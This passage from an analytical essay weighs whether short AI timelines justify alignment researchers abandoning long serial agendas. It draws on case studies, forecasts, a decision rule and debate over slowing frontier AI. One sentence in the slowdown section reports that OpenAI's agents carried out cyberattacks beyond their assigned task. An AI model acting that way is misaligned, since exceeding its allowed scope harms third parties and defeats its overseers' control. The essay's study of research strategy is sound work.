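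### Sorting the stated reasons

The table groups the five endings and changes of priority by the reasons the people involved gave. OpenAI did not explain its decision about Superalignment in detail, so for that case the table relies on Leike and on Kahn's sources.

| Change | How long the work had run | Negative results | Urgency | Loss of people or resources | Better opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
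| MIRI ends its main push on the 2017 directions, 2020 | More than 3 years | Main reason | Part of the reason | Not given | Not given |
| MIRI parts with agent foundations, 2024 | 11 years | Low hopes for the work | Main reason | Not given | Policy looked more promising |
| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, 2024 | 10 months | Not given | Not given | Main reason | Not given |
| DeepMind lowers the priority of sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Less than 2 years | Main reason | Not given | Not given | Not given |
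| DeepMind gives up complete reverse-engineering, 2025 | At least 2 years | A main reason | Supporting reason | Not given | A main reason |

Urgency appears in three of the five rows but is the main reason in only one. This gives premise 4 some support, because researchers at two major organisations say that short timelines affected what they worked on, but it doesn't show that urgency is the usual cause. If everyone had expected powerful AI to arrive twenty years later, OpenAI's team could still have lost its leaders, and linear probes would still have beaten sparse autoencoders.

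In four of the five cases, someone continued a substantial part of the work. The exception is MIRI's 2017 project, where a few staff tried to rescue the ideas but secrecy kept others from taking them up. Counting announcements of dropped agendas would therefore overstate how much serial progress the field lost.

The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Two of the five changes happened at MIRI and two at Google DeepMind, and all five are known because somebody wrote about them. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader thanked Nanda's team for its explanation and remarked, "Most people pivot quietly." A doctoral student who drops a theoretical project because a forecast frightened her is unlikely to publish an explanation. Stated reasons may also be incomplete. Telling donors that time is running out is easier than telling them an idea was bad, and people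 who have lost interest in a project may sincerely blame its results.

### Counting turnover

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many alignment agendas end each year. A rate is necessary because whether pivots are frequent depends on how long the work takes. If every agenda has the same chance of ending in any given year, and nobody resumes it, the share that survives falls as follows:

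| Chance of ending each year | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 0.01% |

These rates are invented. At 5 per cent, most ten-year agendas would finish, but most of the 25-year chains in Soares's example would be cut short. The five cases above cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because they were selected for having ended. Estimating the rate would also require knowing how many agendas could have ended in the same years but did not.

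*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists agendas with their aims, some of the people involved, recent publications and estimated staff numbers. Similar reviews exist for 2023 and 2024, so one could match entries across the years to see which disappear, but this would need care. The 2025 edition has an entry for pragmatic interpretability, with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and the DeepMind team's announcement is among its publications. Comparing titles alone could record a new agenda where established researchers had partly changed their aims. It could also miss a real pivot if a group changed its methods completely but kept the old heading.

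Tracking individual researchers would be more reliable. A study could take everyone named in the 2023 edition, check what they were publishing in 2026, and ask those who had changed agendas whether they would still have done so with twenty more years. Timeline surveys do not answer that question by themselves. The MIRI poll, for example, recorded when researchers expected human-level AI but not whether that forecast had changed anyone's choice of work.

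Short timelines can also reduce serial research without causing any pivots. Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that wanting results within about ten years creates a sense of scarcity and draws people away from deep scientific questions. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The DeepMind team advises giving an exploratory project about two weeks, then looking for a concrete task that can test its findings, and moving on if there is none. Researchers who follow this advice may never begin a theory that takes five years to become testable, and counts of abandoned agendas do not include those that were never begun.

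## When changing agenda is the better choice

Premise 5 is that too little time is left to rebuild what a pivot discards. The unstated assumption is that the abandoned agenda would have succeeded, or at least been more likely to succeed than its replacement. Whether either is true depends on how close the researcher is to a result, how long the new work will take and how soon the deadline comes.

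### The risk of working on the wrong problem

Ord counted serial depth as a reason to start some research early, but his 2014 essay recommends leaving most specialised research until later. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy work would have done more good. She could have relied less on luck by waiting until people knew more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

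He made exceptions for early research that shows a field what to study, earns it academic respect or helps it attract people and money. He did not know how many years ahead serial work had to begin, so he could not weigh the need to start early against the danger of choosing the wrong problem.

The case for waiting is weaker now than it was in 2014. Ord then relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median is now 2038 for transformative AI, defined as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. The two milestones differ, but the expected date has barely changed in twelve years. Someone who waits another decade for a clearer view may have only a couple of years left to act on it.

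Ord's essay also gives a reason to change agendas. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from correcting its course early, because all later work then goes to something better.

A reader of Soares's 2022 essay raised a similar difficulty. Prioritising serial work is most useful if somebody can tell which serial work matters and assign the right people to it. Institutions may be bad at this, and the knowledge they need may come from parallel work. When asked to explain, the reader softened the claim. Serial work can deserve priority even if nobody allocates researchers perfectly, but the worse the field is at choosing, the less it gains by favouring work that looks serial.

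This objection can justify spending some serial time on choosing what to work on. Suppose five long theories look equally promising, only one would work, and a small group can pursue only one. If the group starts immediately, it has a one-in-five chance of picking the right theory. A year of quick studies would raise that to one in two. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that time runs out, starting a year later reduces the group's chance of finishing in time to 85 per cent of what it was. But the studies make the group two and a half times as likely to pick the right theory, so they are well worth the delay.

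### A rule for a single choice

The same reasoning gives a rule for pivots. Suppose that in each year, if time has not run out already, it runs out with probability h. An agenda with d years left produces its result in time only if it gets through all of those years, and the probability of that is

(1 − h)^d.

Let V be the value of the old agenda if it gets enough time, allowing for the chance that it fails anyway. Let V′ be the same for the new agenda, which needs d′ years, including ramp-up and after subtracting any progress that carries over. If an agenda is worth something only once it is finished, the researcher does better by switching when V′ × (1 − h)^d′ is greater than V × (1 − h)^d. Dividing both sides gives

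V′ / V > (1 − h)^(d − d′).

The years she has already spent count in the rule only because they have reduced d, the number of years the old agenda still needs.

The table shows how valuable the new agenda must be, as a multiple of the old one, before switching pays.

| Years left on the old agenda | Years needed for the new one | h = 5% | h = 15% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
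| 6 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.92 | 4.16 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

A researcher who leaves a three-year line of work for a five-year one needs the new work to be worth 1.38 times as much if the yearly risk is 15 per cent, and 2.04 times as much if it is 30 per cent. Someone who leaves an eight-year line for a one-year one needs the new work to be worth only 32 per cent as much, or 8 per cent at the higher risk. Urgency therefore favours the shorter line of work, whether or not that means changing agenda. The argument about serial time applies mainly to researchers who would have to start a long chain of work again. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead moved to problems where it could expect results sooner.

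The second row is the invented researcher from the beginning, who is four years into a ten-year agenda and would need ten more years if she switched. Suppose she gives her old agenda a 10 per cent chance of working if it gets enough time, and success on either agenda is equally valuable. To match it, the new agenda needs a 19 per cent chance of working if h is 15 per cent, and 42 per cent if h is 30 per cent. But if a failed experiment lowers her estimate for the old agenda to 2 per cent, the new one needs only about 4 or 8 per cent, so one bad result can outweigh four years of delay. The chance that each agenda will work often matters more than the deadline, because estimates of it can easily differ by a factor of five.

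Researchers who underestimate d′ will change agendas too often, even if they apply the rule correctly. This is an easy mistake to make when they know the old agenda's obstacles from experience but know the new agenda only from its opening paper. At h = 30 per cent, a new agenda that takes two years needs only a quarter of the value of an old one with six years left to justify the switch. If the new agenda also turns out to take six years, it has to be just as valuable as the old one.

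### What present forecasts imply

Forecasts imply values for h, which nobody can observe directly. *Broad Timelines*, which Ord published in March 2026, describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that can match or beat leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he sees a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord's own 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five.

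Ord breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by US presidential term, with a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives during the current term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later. These figures imply a yearly risk of about 11 per cent until early 2029, 15 per cent for the next four years, 10 per cent for the four after that and about 6 per cent from then on. On Ord's own forecast, the yearly risk is only about 4 per cent for the first five years and 6 or 7 per cent from then until 2038. The 15 per cent column in the table therefore represents a short-timelines view, and the 30 per cent column suits someone who thinks there is an even chance that such AI arrives within about two years.

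Since the risk on these forecasts first rises and then falls, a constant h can be misleading over long periods. At a steady 15 per cent a year, one of the 25-year chains in Soares's example would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing in time. Kokotajlo's actual forecast gives it about 10 per cent. To allow for a changing risk, let S(d) be the chance that at least d years remain. The condition for switching becomes

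V′ / V > S(d) / S(d′).

We can use this version to check premise 5 for the invented researcher. Suppose she had to choose in March 2026. She would finish in March 2032 if she stayed and in March 2036 if she pivoted, so pivoting would lose her the result only if the deadline fell between those dates. If we spread each forecaster's probability evenly between the dates he gives, the chance of this is about 17 per cent for Ord and 18 per cent for Kokotajlo, although their medians are eight years apart. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that she would be too late even if she stayed, while on Ord's forecast she would probably finish in time even after pivoting.

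The pivot is still a worse bet on Kokotajlo's forecast than on Ord's. On Kokotajlo's, it reduces her chance of finishing in time from 44 to 27 per cent, so the new agenda has to be worth about 1.7 times as much as the old one to justify the change. On Ord's, her chance falls from 76 to 59 per cent, and the new agenda has to be worth only 1.3 times as much. Premise 5 is therefore a matter of degree, since both forecasters give some chance that there is enough time to rebuild four years of progress.

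How long alignment researchers have also depends on whether the deadline is AI that matches top experts or superintelligence. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* pointed out that Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence is much broader, with 168 years between the dates by which he gives it a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of arriving. Researchers may therefore have much longer if the deadline is superintelligence.

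### When unfinished work still counts

Under the rule, an agenda is worthless until its last step. If an eight-year agenda instead produces its value in equal yearly instalments, the expected share delivered before time runs out is 52 per cent at h = 15 per cent and 27 per cent at h = 30 per cent. If everything depends on the last step, the shares are 27 and 6 per cent. To justify the change, a one-year replacement for the agenda with yearly instalments therefore has to be worth at least 61 per cent as much at the lower risk and 39 per cent at the higher one. The thresholds are 32 and 8 per cent if everything depends on the last step.

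The case against slower work is also weaker if both agendas produce value every year. To justify leaving a three-year agenda for a five-year one, the new agenda then has to be worth 1.16 times as much at the lower risk and 1.32 times as much at the higher. The deadline matters less whether the new agenda is faster or slower, so researchers can give more weight to which problem is more important.

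Most agendas fall between these extremes. An interpretability group, for example, may produce a useful tool every year even if it never fully explains a network. A researcher can judge which assumption fits her agenda better by asking what others could do with her work if she had to stop next year.

The deadline may not be absolute either. Ord expects the arrival of transformative AI to disrupt plans that have not yet paid off, but he does not claim that they all become worthless. If AI systems can continue unfinished theories, those theories will keep some of their value. However, Ord thinks direct work on AI safety is probably worth more now than it will be once more people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Quick projects gain that extra value right away, while a researcher who spends the next two years ramping up may miss much of it.

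Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five or more years. He once thought transformative AI was too close for him to write another book, which he reckons would need about five years to have a real impact. But with a one-in-five chance of AI arriving first, the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times as good as the second best. He made a similar point in a July interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), where he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 13 per cent. A project with ten times the impact of its alternative would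 still be much better.

### Good choices that add up badly

A field can make a series of sensible choices and still not get the result it needed. Suppose h stays at 30 per cent, so that researchers always expect to have just over three more years. Whenever a researcher finishes a project, she can start either an eight-year theory worth 10 units or a two-year study worth 1 unit. The theory has an expected value of 10 × 0.7^8, or 0.58, while four studies done one after another over the same eight years have a total expected value of 0.91. She therefore chooses a study, and because the calculation is the same two years later, she never starts the theory.

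After ten years of this, she will have completed five studies worth a total of 5 units. If she had started the theory at the beginning, she would have had its 10 units two years earlier.

She may not have made a mistake. When the yearly risk is constant, the expected remaining wait is the same however long one has already waited, and at 30 per cent a year she had only a 3 per cent chance of getting ten years. But if the real risk was 6 per cent a year, she chose badly every time, because the theory then had an expected value of 6.1 and the four studies only 3.0.

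Experience ought to correct her forecast eventually. If she starts out undecided between 30 and 6 per cent, and five years pass without dangerous AI, she should give the higher figure only a 19 per cent probability. But by then she has lost five years she could have spent on the theory. Evidence other than the passage of time also matters. According to *Broad Timelines*, the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. People who expect a short wait today are mostly responding to rapid progress in AI, not repeating a prediction that has already failed.

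### Spreading the work across possible deadlines

A field can protect itself without anyone correctly guessing when AI will arrive, because its members can make different choices. Ord told Wiblin that governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise. People who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare opportunity to build something over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone make the same bet.

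A researcher choosing an agenda needs to know what others are doing as well as how much time is left. The first few short studies may be very useful, but later ones increasingly repeat them. In the earlier example, once this repetition has reduced the value of further short studies by more than 36 per cent, the eight-year theory becomes the better choice even at a yearly risk of 30 per cent.

Under premise 2, extra people cannot speed up a serial chain, so this sort of hedge needs few people. Soares's example has four 25-year chains and needs only four people at a time. A field of several hundred could maintain several long-term theories while most of its members worked on problems that might yield results within two years. It would need several theories because nobody knows which will matter, and each would need at least one potential successor in case its leader leaves.

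Ord's evidence for long projects is weaker than his argument. He mentions Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed when he first heard of it ten years ago. Both succeeded, and he does not say how many similar efforts failed. They also grew by recruiting people, which a theory cannot do. He lists foundational research among worthwhile long projects but gives no example of it.

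A commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepted Ord's broad range of dates but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter saw a 50 per cent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within five years. In that case, the commenter argued, the world will have changed less by then, so people can choose more precisely what to do, and their work will matter more because the danger is greater. The commenter also expected work meant for short timelines to remain useful if there was more time, whereas work meant for long timelines would help less if time was short.

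The point about usefulness is plausible for monitoring tools, tests and training methods, which others can adapt to later models, but less convincing for serial theory. If we turn out to have twelve years, a theory that takes eight has to begin within the next four, and no number of good short projects can replace the years it needs. The commenter's argument supports having most people, but not all, do work suited to short timelines.

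Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives soon, but that the AI safety community may be planning too heavily around it. He says he does not know how that community divides its work. Settling the question would require estimating how many people work on projects that need less than two years, two to five years, or more than five.

Fear of regret may also bias individual researchers against starting long theoretical work. Someone who spends six years on a theory and reaches the deadline in the seventh without finishing will feel foolish, even if the theory was the best choice on the evidence she had. Someone who never starts a theory may feel less regret because she may never find out what she missed.

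### Slowing the approach of the deadline

Researchers could also get more serial time if AI companies advanced more slowly. If the deadline comes two years later than it otherwise would, an agenda with at least two years left becomes 1.38 times as likely to finish in time at h = 15 per cent, and 2.04 times at 30 per cent. Moving from a three-year agenda to a five-year one divides the chance of finishing in time by the same factors, so a two-year slowdown exactly cancels the added deadline risk of a pivot that adds two years. A slowdown also gives everyone the extra years at once, which hiring cannot do.

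In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development. Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He believes that even "an extra year or two", used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

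Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He proposes three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like that of an employee, and check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

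The later steps are much harder than the first. The Indian Express reports that Amodei acknowledges some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and will need government support. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he recognises it would be difficult to verify whether authoritarian states were keeping to an agreement.

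Company support has not settled the matter. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but President Trump refused to slow down. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Some readers suspected Amodei of marketing Anthropic before its planned public offering, while others thought only a complete stop would be enough.

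Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including a speed limit intended to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

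Another objection, from Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

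Serial depth matters to this disagreement, although Lifland does not use the term. One or two extra years would be valuable if most of the remaining work is testing, training fixes and improvements to existing methods, which many people can do at once. Amodei describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so he does not expect researchers to run out of things to study while they wait for new models. Two years would help much less if alignment still needs a theory that would take ten years to develop and that nobody has begun. The longest chains of serial work would hardly benefit if Christiano is right that no delay will last for decades.

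The way a slowdown ends affects how much time it adds. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect development to resume automatically after a pause, whereas somebody would have to make a case for ending a moratorium. But he warns that companies might accumulate computing power during a moratorium, and that many might wait just below the permitted limit and race ahead once it ended. Researchers would then lose part of the time they had gained. A long moratorium might instead come to seem normal and discourage companies from investing in a race.

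### Leaving work that others can continue

Individual researchers have little influence over the deadline, but they can reduce how much work the field loses when they change agendas. If the hypothetical researcher leaves her ten-year agenda after four years and provides no usable notes, a successor will need 11 years to finish it, including ramp-up. If she leaves a written account that preserves three years' worth of her work, the successor will need eight. At h = 15 per cent, this raises the chance of finishing in time from 17 to 27 per cent.

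Spending two months on this account would reduce the chance that her new agenda finishes in time by less than 3 per cent. That is worth it if there is a fair chance that somebody will take up the old agenda. The account should explain which definitions and methods she rejected and why, what she would have tried next, and what result would have persuaded her to give up. Her published papers probably contain little of this. She could also ask a newcomer to attempt the next step while she is still there to answer questions, since she may not notice what she has left out until somebody else gets stuck.

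A handover also makes a pivot easier to reverse. If forecasts of the time left lengthen, or the new agenda fails, the researcher or someone else can return to the old one without repeating most of the work. This is most useful when she is leaving because time seems short, since her forecast may change.
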